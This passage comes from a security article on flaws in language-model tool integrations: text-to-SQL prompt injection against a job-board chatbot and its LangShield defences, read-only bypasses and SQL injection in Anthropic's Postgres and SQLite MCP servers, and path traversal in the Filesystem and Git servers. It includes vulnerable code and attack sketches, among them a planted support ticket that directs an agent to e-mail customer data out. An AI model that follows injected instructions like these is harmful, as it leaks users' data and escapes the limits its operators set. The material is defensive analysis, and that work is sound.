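The check has to be thorough, though. Neuron had a second database tool that its developers intended to be read-only. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-67509*, the tool checked the first word of the query and compared the rest with a list of forbidden words. The tool was written for MySQL, which has a form of `SELECT` that saves its result as a file on the server, and the list did not include it. Enginsight, a security company, reports in its *CVE-2025-67509* that an attacker could write files if the database account had permission, for example into a folder that a web server publishes. Version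 2.8.12 fixed the flaw. Anthropic's Postgres server also had a read-only bypass, which worked differently.

A query that only reads data can also do harm. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, give the example of a request to compare every customer with every similar customer. On a table of 30 million rows, a simple comparison of every row with every other produces up to 900 trillion pairs, and the database runs out of memory. A filter that allows any `SELECT` would let this through, so the application also needs a limit on running time or resource use.

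Query rewriting deals with reads of private data. The developer lists the sensitive tables in a configuration file, with a condition for each. Whenever the model's SQL mentions one of these tables, LangShield replaces the name with a smaller query that returns only the permitted rows. Suppose user 5 persuades the model to write a query for everyone's e-mail address:

```sql
SELECT email FROM users
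```

The database receives this instead:

```sql
SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias
```

The inner query runs first and produces one row, so the outer query can only return user 5's own address. If user 5 claims to be user 2 and the model believes it, the rewritten query becomes:

```sql
SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias
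WHERE user_id = 2
```

The rewritten query now returns no rows. The lie still misleads the model, but the model's SQL no longer controls which rows are available. In the tests, rewriting stopped both the dump of the users table and the read of another user's data, and added an average of 1.87 milliseconds. It does not protect a table that the developer forgets to list. LangShield leaves out database roles, which can restrict an account's access to tables, because developers have to set them up in the database rather than in the framework.

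Query rewriting suits applications where each person may see only their own rows. It helps less where people may see totals but not individual records. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who asks a tax database for the total over all regions, then for the total without the North, where only one taxpayer lives. Both queries are legitimate, but subtracting the second total from the first gives that taxpayer's exact bill. Neither a check on the query type nor a fixed condition on the rows would catch the leak, because it comes from combining the two answers.

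### Loading the data in advance

In the third defence, the application fetches the current user's data before the conversation and puts it in the prompt, so the model has less reason to query the database. Pedro and colleagues report that this stops the same two attacks as rewriting. It is practical only for small amounts of data, since longer prompts cost more and take longer to process.

In LangShield, however, the model skips the database query only if it judges the preloaded data sufficient to answer. Someone else's address isn't in that data, so the model may still query the database when an attacker asks for it. For preloading to reliably prevent this, the developer would also have to remove the model's access to the table, which the team recommends for sensitive information in general.

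### A second model as a guard

None of these measures stops a planted job description from falsifying an answer, because the query that retrieves it is a legitimate `SELECT` on a public table. To address this, the team added a guard, a second language model that checks whether the query results seem to contain an injection. The guard has no access to the database. If it reports an injection, the main model does not receive the rows.

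The guard's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. On 60 stored-attack prompts from the analysts, GPT-3.5 caught 55% when it was given only the results, 88% when it was also given the user's question, and 100% when it had to write a thought about the results first. GPT-4's detection rate fell across the same conditions, from 98% to 95% to 93%. Rebuff, a general-purpose prompt injection detector, caught 78% with GPT-3.5 and 80% with GPT-4. The team suspected that Rebuff's instructions were too general, since they don't mention SQL, and that ordinary rows around the planted text made it harder to match with known attacks.

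The final version put a smaller, faster detector in front of GPT-3.5. In a test on 1,120 malicious prompts, it caught 99.55%, or all but five.

That figure shows only that the guard detects attacks of a familiar kind. The 1,120 prompts were the analysts' stored attacks plus variations that a language model had generated from them, so they were not 1,120 separate ideas. The analysts had written the originals to deceive job-search chatbots that had no guard. Nobody tried prompts against the guard and then developed the ones it missed, as a real attacker would. The team had also used prompts from the same collection to choose among the guard's three designs. Pedro and colleagues list targeted circumvention among the guard's main limitations, and an attacker who posts jobs on a public site can keep trying until an attack gets through.

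In a smaller test for false alarms, the guard raised none on 150 harmless query results generated by GPT-4. The true rate could still be as high as about 2%, because the usual statistical upper bound after zero errors is three divided by the number of tries. On a site with 10,000 questions a day, a 2% rate would wrongly block about 200 answers a day.

The speed figure is doubtful too. The team reports a total of 64.15 seconds and an average of about 0.43 seconds per check. That average is right if they timed 150 samples, but they describe timing 60 malicious prompts, which would make it about 1.07 seconds. Ordinary traffic would probably be slower still, because the small detector saves time by flagging malicious results without calling GPT-3.5, while harmless results always go on to the larger model. Without the small detector, the 60 prompts took 147.30 seconds, or about two and a half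 seconds each. This is tolerable for a chat window, but it is hundreds of times longer than checking and rewriting take together.

The query check and the row restriction are the best starting point for someone building such an assistant today, since both handle the same SQL the same way every time. The guard is worth adding to protect against falsified answers, which the other two don't prevent.

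### Flaws recorded in the frameworks

Pedro and colleagues acknowledge in the magazine article that public reports of attackers destroying a company's database in this way are rare. They suggest this is because companies disclose little and the systems are still new. As evidence that the danger is real, they cite three entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One is the read-only bypass in Neuron, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67509* (2025) dates to 10 December 2025. Another is CVE-2024-8309, which they don't describe.

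They give the remaining number as CVE-2024-36189, probably a misprint for CVE-2023-36189. NVD's *CVE-2023-36189* describes an SQL injection flaw in LangChain's SQL chain, the component they studied. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-36188* (2024) and CIRCL's *CVE-2024-36190* (2024), from Luxembourg's computer incident centre, show that the numbers immediately before and after the printed one belong to a different kind of flaw in Adobe's website software.

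NVD lists LangChain versions before 0.0.247 as affected by the 2023 flaw. The earliest job-board tests used version 0.0.189, which is in that range. The conference version used 0.1.0, which is later than the fix, and the attacks still worked, so upgrading the library was not enough to make an application safe. NVD's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 may also mislead, because it is based on an attacker who can read data but not alter or delete it. The database account determines what an attacker can do, and the job board's account allowed everything.

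### Newer models and newer tests

The success rates from the job board are out of date. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 are several generations old, and developers have since trained models to resist the cruder forms of prompt injection. In 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried to reproduce techniques like those from the job board and found that the override phrases no longer worked.

The failed prompts don't show that the problem has gone away. The test application, TicketOracle, had no text-to-SQL component, and the researchers left an SQL version for future work. They also did not try to improve the prompts after the simple ones failed. One unsuccessful attempt proves little, since the attack that failed on GPT-4 in 2023 later succeeded.

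Several of the job-board attacks never told the model to ignore its instructions. Asking an unrestricted database assistant for a list of users doesn't require it to break any rule, and the model often has no information about whether the user is an administrator or a stranger. Better training against manipulation would do little to prevent attacks of this kind.

Wang and colleagues tested more recent systems with databases behind them in an attack study published in June 2026. They attacked six data agents, which are assistants that answer business questions by running a series of SQL queries and Python programs. Four were open-source, three of these running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, and two were commercial services, Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent. One of the study's 14 techniques closely resembles the stored attacks on the job board. The attacker puts SQL into a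 table cell or a column comment, and the agent reads it and copies it into its next query.

The researchers had a language model write 25 attacks for each technique, fitted to the tables of real databases, and ran 3,075 tests. They had sorted the agents' weaknesses into eight types. Every agent was vulnerable to at least five types, and every type appeared in at least three agents. One type covers planted SQL along with false facts and other planted text, so these counts don't show how often SQL injection succeeded. DataInterpreter seemed the least exposed because its limited abilities meant it often failed to connect a task to the database.

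Wang and colleagues chose all their attacks in advance and did not adjust them after running them, which probably makes the attacks look weaker than they would be if an attacker could revise them. The prompts used to test LangShield's guard did not adapt to it either, but in that case this made the defence look better than it was.

One of the eight weaknesses takes no skill to exploit. Many companies connect a data agent to the database through a single shared account, which can read far more than most of the people using it. The database can't identify the individual user, so it can't apply that user's permissions. In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent for a guide to every tax table, with a few sample rows from each. The agent then opens a table of taxpayers' personal details that the user's own account cannot read.

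## SQL injection in Anthropic's Postgres and SQLite connectors

The job board's database account could do anything, so an attacker only had to get the model to write a harmful query. Anthropic's MCP server for PostgreSQL ran any SQL the model wrote, but Anthropic designed it to allow only reads. Anthropic published it as a reference implementation, sample code that shows developers how to build such a server. It published another for SQLite, a small database engine that keeps a whole database in one file. Researchers later reported flaws in both servers and called them SQL injection, though the two flaws need different fixes.

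### Leaving a read-only transaction

A transaction is a group of database statements that take effect together if the program ends it with `COMMIT`, and not at all if it ends with `ROLLBACK`. PostgreSQL lets a program open a read-only transaction, in which it refuses every attempt to write. The Postgres server relied on this feature. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reproduces the code, which comes down to a few lines of JavaScript:

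```js
const client = await pool.connect();
try {
  await client.query("BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY");
  const result = await client.query(sql);   // sql comes from the tool call
  return asText(result.rows);
} finally {
  client.query("ROLLBACK");
  client.release();
}
```

`pool` is a set of open database connections that the server reuses from one tool call to the next. The server takes a connection, opens the read-only transaction, runs the model's SQL and rolls back. If the model sends a statement to delete every table, PostgreSQL returns an error and deletes nothing.

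This is a sounder design than the list of forbidden words in Neuron's tool, because the database engine itself decides what counts as a write. But the protection lasts only as long as the transaction, and `client.query` accepts several statements in one string, separated by semicolons. An attacker can therefore put a statement that ends the transaction in front of the one that does the damage:

```sql
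BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY;   -- from the server
-- From the tool call, in a single string:
--   a statement that ends the transaction
--   a statement that changes or deletes data
ROLLBACK;                      -- from the server, with nothing left to undo
```

The change is already permanent when the `ROLLBACK` arrives, and PostgreSQL issues a warning that no transaction is in progress. Anyone still running this server can search the database log for that warning.

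In Datadog's example, a visitor asks a chatbot to run such a string exactly as written. Datadog gives no figure for how often a model would comply, and a cautious model might refuse. The read-only transaction was meant as a safeguard in case the model complied.

### What a restricted account leaves open

Datadog recommends connecting the server through a low-privilege database account, whether or not the code is patched. If the account can only read, the attacker's second statement fails even outside the transaction, because PostgreSQL also checks the account's permissions.

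A restricted account can still change its own connection's settings, such as the statement timeout, which is the longest a query may run before the database cancels it. Datadog ended the transaction and then set the timeout to one millisecond. If it had changed the setting inside the transaction, the server's `ROLLBACK` would have restored the old value.

The connection then went back to the pool with the new timeout. Any later query that took longer than a millisecond on that connection failed, even if it came from another user. By default the pool closes a connection after 10 seconds without use, which clears the setting, but a connection on a busy system may rarely be idle that long. An attacker can use this to make the assistant useless to everyone who shares it, but not to read or delete data.

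### One statement per call and a fresh connection

Datadog's repair changes how the server sends the query and what it does with the connection afterwards:

```js
const result = await client.query({
  name: "sandboxed-statement",
  text: sql,
  values: [],
});
// and, once the transaction has been rolled back:
client.release(true);
```

The name turns the query into a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL parses as a separate step before running it. Each prepared statement can contain only one command. PostgreSQL's documentation describes the same limit for a related call in its C library, where the string may contain semicolons but not more than one actual command. The limit comes from the protocol between programs and the database, and the documentation notes that it also helps against SQL injection.

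The list of values is empty, so this repair doesn't separate data from commands as the repair for `look_up_order` did. Neuron's PHP tool also prepared the model's SQL, but this didn't protect it because an attacker needed only one harmful statement. In the Postgres server, though, a single harmful statement still runs inside the read-only transaction. If the attacker uses it to end the transaction, there is no second statement to do the damage.

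`client.release(true)` closes the connection instead of returning it to the pool, which discards any changed settings. The fixed query name is another reason to close the connection. According to *Queries* in the manual for node-postgres, the database library the server uses, the library tracks query names for each connection and has the database parse a named query only once. A reused connection would therefore not parse a different query under the same name. Opening a new connection for each call takes a little time, but users of a chat assistant are unlikely to notice.

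The repaired tool can still read everything its account can read. Pauly, in *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*, points out that the server doesn't limit how long a query runs or how many rows it returns, and has no way to exclude a table or column. A model could read a column of secret keys, or tie up a connection for an hour with a query that only waits. Pauly sells a competing product, but these gaps are easy to confirm in the code above. The simplest way to protect the secret keys is to give the server an account that can't read them.

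### A support ticket that adds another ticket

Trend Micro, a security company, reported the SQLite flaw in June 2025. The company's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* uses an invented support desk to show what the flaw could lead to. Customers submit tickets through a web form, and the SQLite server stores them. An AI agent later works through the tickets marked "open", either by itself or for a support engineer. The agent can also send e-mail and access customer data.

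Suppose the kitchen shop ran its support desk like this, with new tickets marked "pending" until a filter had checked them for prompt injection. The faulty line would be the one that builds the SQL:

```python
sql = ("INSERT INTO tickets (customer_id, body, status) "
       f"VALUES ({customer_id}, '{body}', 'pending')")
```

The customer's message goes between the quotation marks as `body`. An attacker can close the quotation early, finish the row and write another one. Apart from the end of the original line, which the attacker turns into a comment, the database receives this:

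```sql
INSERT INTO tickets (customer_id, body, status)
VALUES (118, 'My kettle leaks.', 'pending'),
       (118, '[instructions for the agent]', 'open')
```

The shop now has two tickets from one message. The complaint about the kettle has yet to go through the filter. The other ticket is already open, so it bypasses the filter, and the agent reads it along with the genuine ones. In Trend Micro's scenario, where a second SQL statement adds the ticket, the planted instructions are to e-mail a file of customer data to the attacker. The agent follows them, using its own permission to send mail.

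Here the conventional flaw comes first and delivers the prompt injection, the reverse of the order in the attacks on the newsletter tool and aws-mcp-server. When submitting the form, the attacker doesn't have to talk to the model or know which tools it has, but the planted instructions work only if the agent has a suitable tool.

An attacker does not always need SQL injection to get instructions from a database to an agent. Willison (2025), a developer who writes about the security of language models, discusses an attack on an assistant connected to Supabase, a hosted database service, in which instructions in an ordinary support ticket were enough. Trend Micro's attacker needs SQL injection only to control the `status` column and so get past the filter. If the shop had no filter, the same instructions would reach the agent through a normal insert. Fixing the SQL also won't stop any prompt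 injections that the filter misses.

### Which promise each tool broke

Datadog calls the Postgres flaw "a good old SQL Injection", but acknowledges that the name might seem odd for a tool designed to run arbitrary queries. The usual definition of SQL injection doesn't fit because the developer never meant the query string to be treated as data.

There is still a case for calling this SQL injection. The server puts the model's SQL between two statements of its own, much as the carelessly written `look_up_order` put an order number between quotation marks. In both cases, the input ends the enclosing structure early and continues outside it.

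The Postgres tool failed to restrict queries to reading, which is a failure of permissions. Public records use different names for similar flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, on a database server from another developer, describes both SQL injection and a failure to enforce read-only mode. Node.js Security classifies a flaw of this kind as improper access control. Access control is the more useful label for developers, because someone who hears "SQL injection" will try to fix the flaw with placeholders, and the Postgres tool has no values to put in them.

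The SQLite server also failed to restrict queries as intended. Its `write_query` tool was supposed to accept only statements that insert, update or delete rows. *Fix* (eilonc-dev, 2025), a change proposed to Anthropic's code in April 2025, noted that the tool refused only `SELECT`. It therefore also ran `DROP`, which deletes whole tables, and `ATTACH`, which opens another database file. The proposed change would accept only statements beginning with `INSERT`, `UPDATE` or `DELETE`.

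Another of the server's tools had an SQL injection flaw in the strict sense. `describe_table` takes the name of a table and lists its columns. Theory Delta's *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check* (2026), a review of several such servers, quotes the line responsible:

```python
results = db._execute_query(
    f"PRAGMA table_info({arguments['table_name']})")
```

`PRAGMA` is SQLite's keyword for commands about the database itself. The tool is supposed to treat its argument as a name, but this line makes the argument part of a command. Theory Delta gives an example in which the supposed name continues with a second statement that deletes a table. That probably wouldn't work, because Python's documentation says that `execute()`, the standard function for running SQL on SQLite, raises an error if the string contains more than one statement. An attacker limited to one statement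 can't add much after the table name, so this may be the least dangerous case of SQL injection in either server, even though it is the clearest.

The support ticket is also SQL injection, because the shop meant the customer's message to be treated as data. Trend Micro places the fault in the SQLite server, but the mistake happened earlier, when a program or a model put the message into the SQL statement. `write_query` receives the finished statement, with nothing to mark which part a customer wrote. A model might avoid the mistake by handling the quotation marks correctly, but a developer can't rely on that. The server is partly to blame because its tool offered no way to send the message separately from the statement.

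eilonc-dev's proposed fix would have made `write_query` behave as documented, because `execute()` allows only one statement and the check would have restricted that statement's first word. It would not have stopped the planted ticket, because the statement that adds two rows begins with `INSERT` and the tool is meant to insert rows.

### The semicolon check

Anthropic had no plans for a patch, so Trend Micro published one for developers to add themselves:

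```python
sql, params = arguments["query"], tuple(arguments.get("params", []))
if ";" in sql:
    raise ValueError("stacked queries blocked")
results = db._execute_query(sql, params)
```

The check in the second line would do little good. It rejects any string with a semicolon to block a second statement, but `execute()` already blocks one. Trend Micro's version of the attack adds a statement, so it should fail for the same reason. It would succeed in a copy of the server that used Python's `executescript()`, which can run several statements. The single `INSERT` with two rows has no semicolon between its rows, so it passes both the check and `execute()`.

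The check would also block harmless queries. If the message is part of the SQL string, a customer who writes "The kettle leaks; please send a new one" gets an error. A model that ends its query with a semicolon, as many SQL examples do, gets one too. PostgreSQL's rule is more precise because the database counts commands after parsing the string and ignores semicolons inside a quoted value.

Trend Micro also suggests changing `isolation_level`, a setting in Python's SQLite library, to help block multiple statements. Python's documentation says this setting controls when the library opens transactions. It doesn't affect how many statements a string may contain.

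The useful part of the patch is `params`, which lets the caller send values separately. However, it is optional. A model that has always written complete statements can go on doing so, with the customer's message in the SQL and an empty list of parameters, and the patch will run them as before. For the protection to be reliable, the developer has to write the statement:

```python
def create_ticket(customer_id, body):   # customer_id comes from the login session
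    db.execute(
        "INSERT INTO tickets (customer_id, body, status) "
        "VALUES (?, ?, 'pending')",
        (customer_id, body))
```

Whatever the customer types is now the body of one ticket, which starts as pending. The message may still contain instructions for the agent, but it must pass through the filter like any other message. For a web form, this function doesn't need to be a tool, because the application can call it directly and keep the model out of the process until someone reads the ticket.

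`describe_table` needs a different fix because a placeholder can stand for a value but not a table name. The tool should check the name against a list of permitted tables and reject any name not on it, as Trend Micro recommends.

SQLite has no user accounts, so a developer can't restrict it in the way Datadog recommends for PostgreSQL. If a tool must accept any SQL, the developer can instead use Python to register an authoriser, a function that SQLite calls to check the operations in a statement and that can deny them. An authoriser could block `DROP` and `ATTACH` without examining the wording of the query. It would not stop the planted ticket, which arrives by a permitted insertion into a permitted table.

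### From first report to archive

The Postgres flaw was public knowledge only nine months after someone first reported it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic releases the Postgres server with the flaw in it |
| 27 November 2024 | A security researcher reports the flaw to Anthropic |
| 1 April 2025 | A Datadog engineer, unaware of that report, submits another with a patch |
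| 9 April 2025 | Zed Industries, which maintains its own copy of the server, receives Datadog's patch and releases it the same day; eilonc-dev proposes the change to the SQLite server |
| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic repairs the Postgres source code and archives both servers |
| 11 June 2025 | Trend Micro reports the SQLite flaw |
| 10 July 2025 | Anthropic marks the Postgres server as deprecated |
| 21 August 2025 | Datadog publishes its findings |

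Anthropic told Trend Micro that the flaw was "out of scope" because the SQLite code was an archived demonstration. This is easy to defend for a report that arrived 13 days after the code was archived. Trend Micro acknowledges that Anthropic clearly described the code as a reference implementation not intended for production use. The maintainers had closed eilonc-dev's proposal on the day they archived the code, saying they wanted to concentrate on fewer servers.

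The same defence is weaker for the Postgres server. Anthropic heard about that flaw eight days after the release, while the server was still a current project, and took six months to repair the source code. It never published the repair, so the flaw remains in version 0.6.2 on npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, and in the version on Docker Hub. A developer who reads the repaired source code could easily assume that the package includes the repair.

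The archive also contains twelve other reference servers, including one for the messaging service Slack. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes how the Slack server could leak data through links. Its author reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025, two days before the servers were archived.

### Archived code that people still install

Archiving a project stops work on it but does not remove it from npm or from users' computers. When Datadog published its findings, developers were downloading the deprecated Postgres package 21,000 times a week and the Docker version 1,000 times.

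Downloads have since risen. Pauly counted 100,059 npm downloads in November 2025 and 312,391 in a later month, apparently April 2026, or about 73,000 a week. Around the same time, Socket, a company that monitors software packages, reported 61,057 a week in *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres*, about three times Datadog's figure.

Download counts don't show how many people use a package, because automated tests may download it every time they run. Pauly expects that many of the other downloads are for demonstrations and experiments on small databases, where the flaw matters little. Neither Pauly nor Socket can say how many copies are connected to a company's real data. Still, downloads tripled in eight months, so it seems unlikely that only old, forgotten installations remain.

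Pauly attributes the demand partly to the warning's location. Under the archive's notice, which Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search* reproduces, there are no security guarantees and there will be no future fixes. But a developer who copies the installation command from an old tutorial or gets it from a chatbot may never open the archive. Socket's page still shows the package's own description, with its promise of "read-only access to PostgreSQL databases".

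The Docker image for version 3.0.12 of Flowise, a tool for building applications around language models, includes the vulnerable version of the package, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage : npm : @modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres*. A company searching for the package therefore has to look inside its Docker images as well as in its own list of dependencies. The image has about 5.6 million downloads, but this figure doesn't measure how many systems are vulnerable, because an attacker gains nothing from a copy that nobody has connected to a database.

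Trend Micro reports that developers forked (copied) the SQLite server more than 5,000 times before it was archived, and concludes that thousands of AI agents now contain the flaw. This figure needs more caution, because the server shared a repository with Anthropic's other reference servers, and GitHub counts forks for a whole repository. Ecosyste.ms' *Model Context Protocol Servers* recorded 660 forks of that repository within about two months of its creation. The total would include people who copied the project to work on the Slack server or just to suggest a correction. The number of SQLite servers in use could therefore be far below 5,000, but it could also be higher, since people can install the server without forking anything.

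The Model Context Protocol website advises users of reference servers to specify an exact version and update it when a security fix comes out. Archived servers will get no more fixes, so their users have to replace the package. Datadog advises against using the Postgres server with any database where writes must be prevented. For users who can't move away from it, Datadog points to the Zed Industries fork, `@zeddotdev/postgres-context-server`, which is fixed in version 0.1.4. Users of the SQLite server can fix their own copy or look for a maintained fork. *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)* announces that one such fork gained support for parameterised queries in September 2025.

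Anyone replacing the Postgres package should check the new name letter by letter. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records a malicious npm package called `mcp-server-postgres`, which imitated Anthropic's `@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres`. Its code ran during installation, without needing a model or a database, and sent details of the computer, including its network name, to an outside server.

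## Path traversal in file and repository tools

PostgreSQL could at least reject a forbidden statement on its own. The only check on the shop's `read_manual` tool is the operating system, which opens any file that the shop's server account has permission to read. PortSwigger shows how an attacker can exploit a tool that looks harmless, using the example of a similar tool that takes a file name.

### From a file name to an opened file

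The careless version of the tool joins two strings:

```python
def read_manual(filename):
    with open("/srv/manuals/" + filename, encoding="utf-8") as f:
        return f.read()
```

When a customer asks how to descale a kettle, the model calls the tool with `kettle-300.txt`, and the function opens `/srv/manuals/kettle-300.txt`. When an attacker asks for `../config/payments.ini`, as in the earlier example of a chained attack, the function builds the path `/srv/manuals/../config/payments.ini`. The operating system follows this path from left to right. It enters `srv` and then `manuals`, goes back up to `srv` at the two dots, then enters `config` and opens `/srv/config/payments.ini`.

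A filter that rejects any name with two dots in it would block harmless files such as `1.0..2.0`. Two dots lead upwards only when they make up a whole step of the path. The filter would also miss dangerous paths that have no dots. Model Context Protocol's *path_security*, the documentation for a set of safety functions in the protocol's Python toolkit, warns that a full path can replace the intended folder. In Python, `Path("/data") / "/etc/passwd"` gives `/etc/passwd`.

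Symbolic links can also get past a filter that checks only the name. A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to a file or folder elsewhere, and a program that opens the link gets the target. A link called `latest.txt` in the manuals folder could lead anywhere on the server.

The reliable repair is to find out where the path really ends and then check that location:

```python
MANUALS = Path("/srv/manuals").resolve()

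def read_manual(filename):
    path = (MANUALS / filename).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(MANUALS):
        raise ValueError("no such manual")
    return path.read_text(encoding="utf-8")
```

`resolve()` resolves any `..` steps and follows symbolic links. `is_relative_to()` then compares whole folder names, so a file in `/srv/manuals-old` does not count as inside `/srv/manuals`. The last line opens the checked path rather than the name from the tool call.

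The server has to resolve a path before checking it, because `is_relative_to()` doesn't look at the disk. It would accept the unresolved path `/srv/manuals/../config/payments.ini` because that path begins with `/srv/manuals`. In November 2026, hironakamura_ai tested this with FastMCP, a library for writing MCP servers, in *FastMCPのファイル公開、相対パス判定はresolve後に*. The test read two files outside the shared folder, although `is_relative_to()` had returned true for both.

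The protocol's toolkit includes a function called `safe_join` that resolves and compares paths in the same way. As with the repaired `read_manual`, its result is valid only at the moment of the check. If another program replaces a folder with a link after the check but before the tool opens the file, the tool follows the link. Where other programs can change the folder, the Model Context Protocol's advice is to open files with `O_NOFOLLOW`, which makes the operating system refuse a link, or to use system features that confine a program to one folder. Confinement is stronger because `O_NOFOLLOW` applies only to the last part of the path, so the tool would still follow a link that replaced a parent folder.

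Because the shop has a fixed set of manuals, it could also avoid the problem by having the model supply a product number and the application look up the file name in its own table. An attacker could then request the wrong manual but no other file.

### A folder with a similar name

A lookup table is no use for a tool that has to open whatever files the user keeps in a folder. Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server is a tool of this kind. It lets an assistant read, write and list files and create folders, and the user names the permitted folders when starting it. In March 2025, the security company Cymulate found two ways out of those folders. Beber, in *EscapeRoute*, Cymulate's account of the research, reproduces the faulty check. Its main line is essentially this:

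```js
const isAllowed = allowedDirectories.some(dir => requested.startsWith(dir));
```

By this point the server had resolved any parent-directory steps, so an attacker couldn't use `..` to leave the shared folder. But `startsWith` only compares characters and ignores folder boundaries. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, by a researcher who found the same flaw independently, gives the example of a user who shares only `/mnt/finance/data`. The path `/mnt/finance/data-archived` starts with the same characters, so the assistant could open the archive too.

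This flaw, CVE-2025-53110, exposed only files and folders whose paths began with the permitted path, but people often name backups and old copies by adding to the original name. An attacker could easily learn the permitted path. Beber got it by asking Claude, and the server's error message for a refused request also listed every permitted folder. The attacker would have had to guess the neighbouring folder's name, because a request to list `/mnt/finance` itself would fail the check.

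The comparison needs to include the separator that ends a folder name:

```js
const isAllowed = allowedDirectories.some(dir =>
  requested === dir || requested.startsWith(dir + path.sep));
```

`/mnt/finance/data-archived` does not begin with `/mnt/finance/data/`, so the server now refuses it.

### A link that the error handler let through

Cymulate's other finding, CVE-2025-53109, gave access to the whole disk. The server did check where links led, but its error handling undid the result. In simplified form, with `isAllowed` as a function, the code looked like this:

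```js
try {
  const real = await fs.realpath(requested);       // follows links
  if (!isAllowed(real)) throw new Error("Access denied");
  return real;
} catch (error) {
  // For new files that don't exist yet, check the parent folder
  const parent = await fs.realpath(path.dirname(requested));
  if (!isAllowed(parent)) throw new Error("Access denied");
  return requested;
}
```

Beber made a link to `/etc/sudoers`, the file that controls who may run commands as an administrator. The server resolved the link, found that the target was outside the permitted folders and raised an error. But it raised the error inside a `try` block, so the `catch` block caught it.

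The programmers had written that block for new files. A file that does not exist yet has no real path, so the server checks the folder that will contain it. For Beber's link, the server checked the folder that held the link, and that folder passed. The function then returned the unresolved path, and the next function to open it followed the link to `/etc/sudoers`.

The `catch` block should handle only the error it was written for, which Node.js labels `ENOENT`:

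```js
} catch (error) {
  if (error.code !== "ENOENT") throw error;   // ENOENT: nothing there
  // ... check the parent folder as before
}
```

A write can still escape the permitted folders through a link whose target does not exist yet. Such a link also produces `ENOENT`, so its parent folder would pass the check again, and writing to the link would create the target. To prevent this, the tool should create new files with the `wx` flag, which makes the operation fail if anything already has that name, even a broken link.

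An attacker who can write files anywhere can soon run programs too. Beber used a link to add an entry to the folder of tasks that macOS starts at login, and the Calculator app opened the next time the user logged in.

To use this flaw, an attacker first has to get a symbolic link onto the disk. Beber did this from a low-privileged account on the same computer, then typed the request into a Claude session running with higher privileges. Few people share a computer this way. The link is more likely to come from a downloaded code repository, because the version-control program Git can store symbolic links.

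In one test, Claude used the folder that held the link, then looked up its permitted folders and noticed that this one was not among them. It commented that this might be a security vulnerability, but the server had already given it access.

### Fixed versions and similar flaws

Cymulate reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released the fix on 1 July. OSV has an entry for each flaw, *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) for the similar folder name and *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) for the links. Both entries list the affected versions as everything up to 0.6.2 and everything from 2025.1.14 until the fix in 2025.7.1. Both give a severity of 7.3 out of 10, although the first flaw exposed neighbouring folders and the second exposed the whole disk.

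The records differ on which version under the older numbering scheme also contains the fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) lists 0.6.4, while the text of OSV's entries implies 0.6.3. Users can avoid the question by installing 2025.7.1 or later.

Other developers made similar mistakes with links. According to Mend.io's *CVE-2025-67366* (2026), a file server published by SylphxAI checked each path before resolving links, then followed the links when it read the file. Version 0.6.0 fixed this. OSV's *GHSA-j893-m93w-jwjw* (2026) reports that version 3.4.0 of fast-filesystem-mcp also failed to resolve links before checking paths.

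AgentKit Works' *Why does the official MCP filesystem server keep breaking on Windows?* (2026) counted four open path-handling bugs in Anthropic's server on Windows in November 2026, two of them gaps in the security check. AgentKit Works sells a debugging kit for such problems, but it gives each bug's number in the project's public tracker, so anyone can look them up. Until the maintainers close these gaps, it is safer for Windows users to run the server under an account that cannot read anything sensitive.

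### A repository limit that the Git server ignored

Git records the history of a project's files in a hidden subfolder called `.git`. The project folder and its history together make up a repository. With Anthropic's Git MCP server, an assistant can look through a repository's history and record new changes. The `--repository` option is supposed to limit the server to one repository.

Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, from a company that sells security software for AI agents, shows why the limit had no effect. The server opened a repository like this:

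```python
repo_path = Path(arguments["repo_path"])   # from the tool call
repo = git.Repo(repo_path)
```

In CVE-2025-68145, the server never compared `repo_path` with the repository the user had chosen. An attacker could therefore reach another repository by giving its full path in a tool call, without using `..` or symbolic links.

By itself, the missing check exposed only folders that were already repositories. But the server's `git_init` tool could create a repository in any folder the server could reach (CVE-2025-68143). An attacker could have the assistant turn the folder containing the user's SSH login keys into a repository, then use the other tools to read its contents.

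The attacker would do this through indirect prompt injection, for example by putting instructions in a project's README or in a bug report. Cyata gives no figures for how often a model would follow them. It also points out that the stolen text goes only to the model, so the attacker needs another tool to send it out.

### A branch name that Git reads as an option

The server's tool for comparing versions of a file had a different flaw, CVE-2025-68144:

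```python
def git_diff(repo, target, context_lines=3):
    return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

`target` should be the name of a branch or a commit, which is a saved version of the project. The library passes it to Git as a separate argument without using a shell, so the semicolon that worked on aws-mcp-server would do nothing here. But Git treats an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, and its `--output` option writes the comparison to a file. An attacker who supplies that option as the target can therefore use a tool meant only to display changes to overwrite any file the server has permission to write. The file usually ends up empty because the comparison is usually empty.

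The repair has two parts, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package*. The server rejects a target that starts with a hyphen, then asks Git whether the name refers to anything in the repository:

```python
def git_diff(repo, target, context_lines=3):
    if target.startswith("-"):
        raise ValueError("not a branch or commit")
    repo.rev_parse(target)        # raises an error for an unknown name
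    return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

The tool for switching branches, `git_checkout`, had the same flaw and received the same repair.

### Four rounds of repairs

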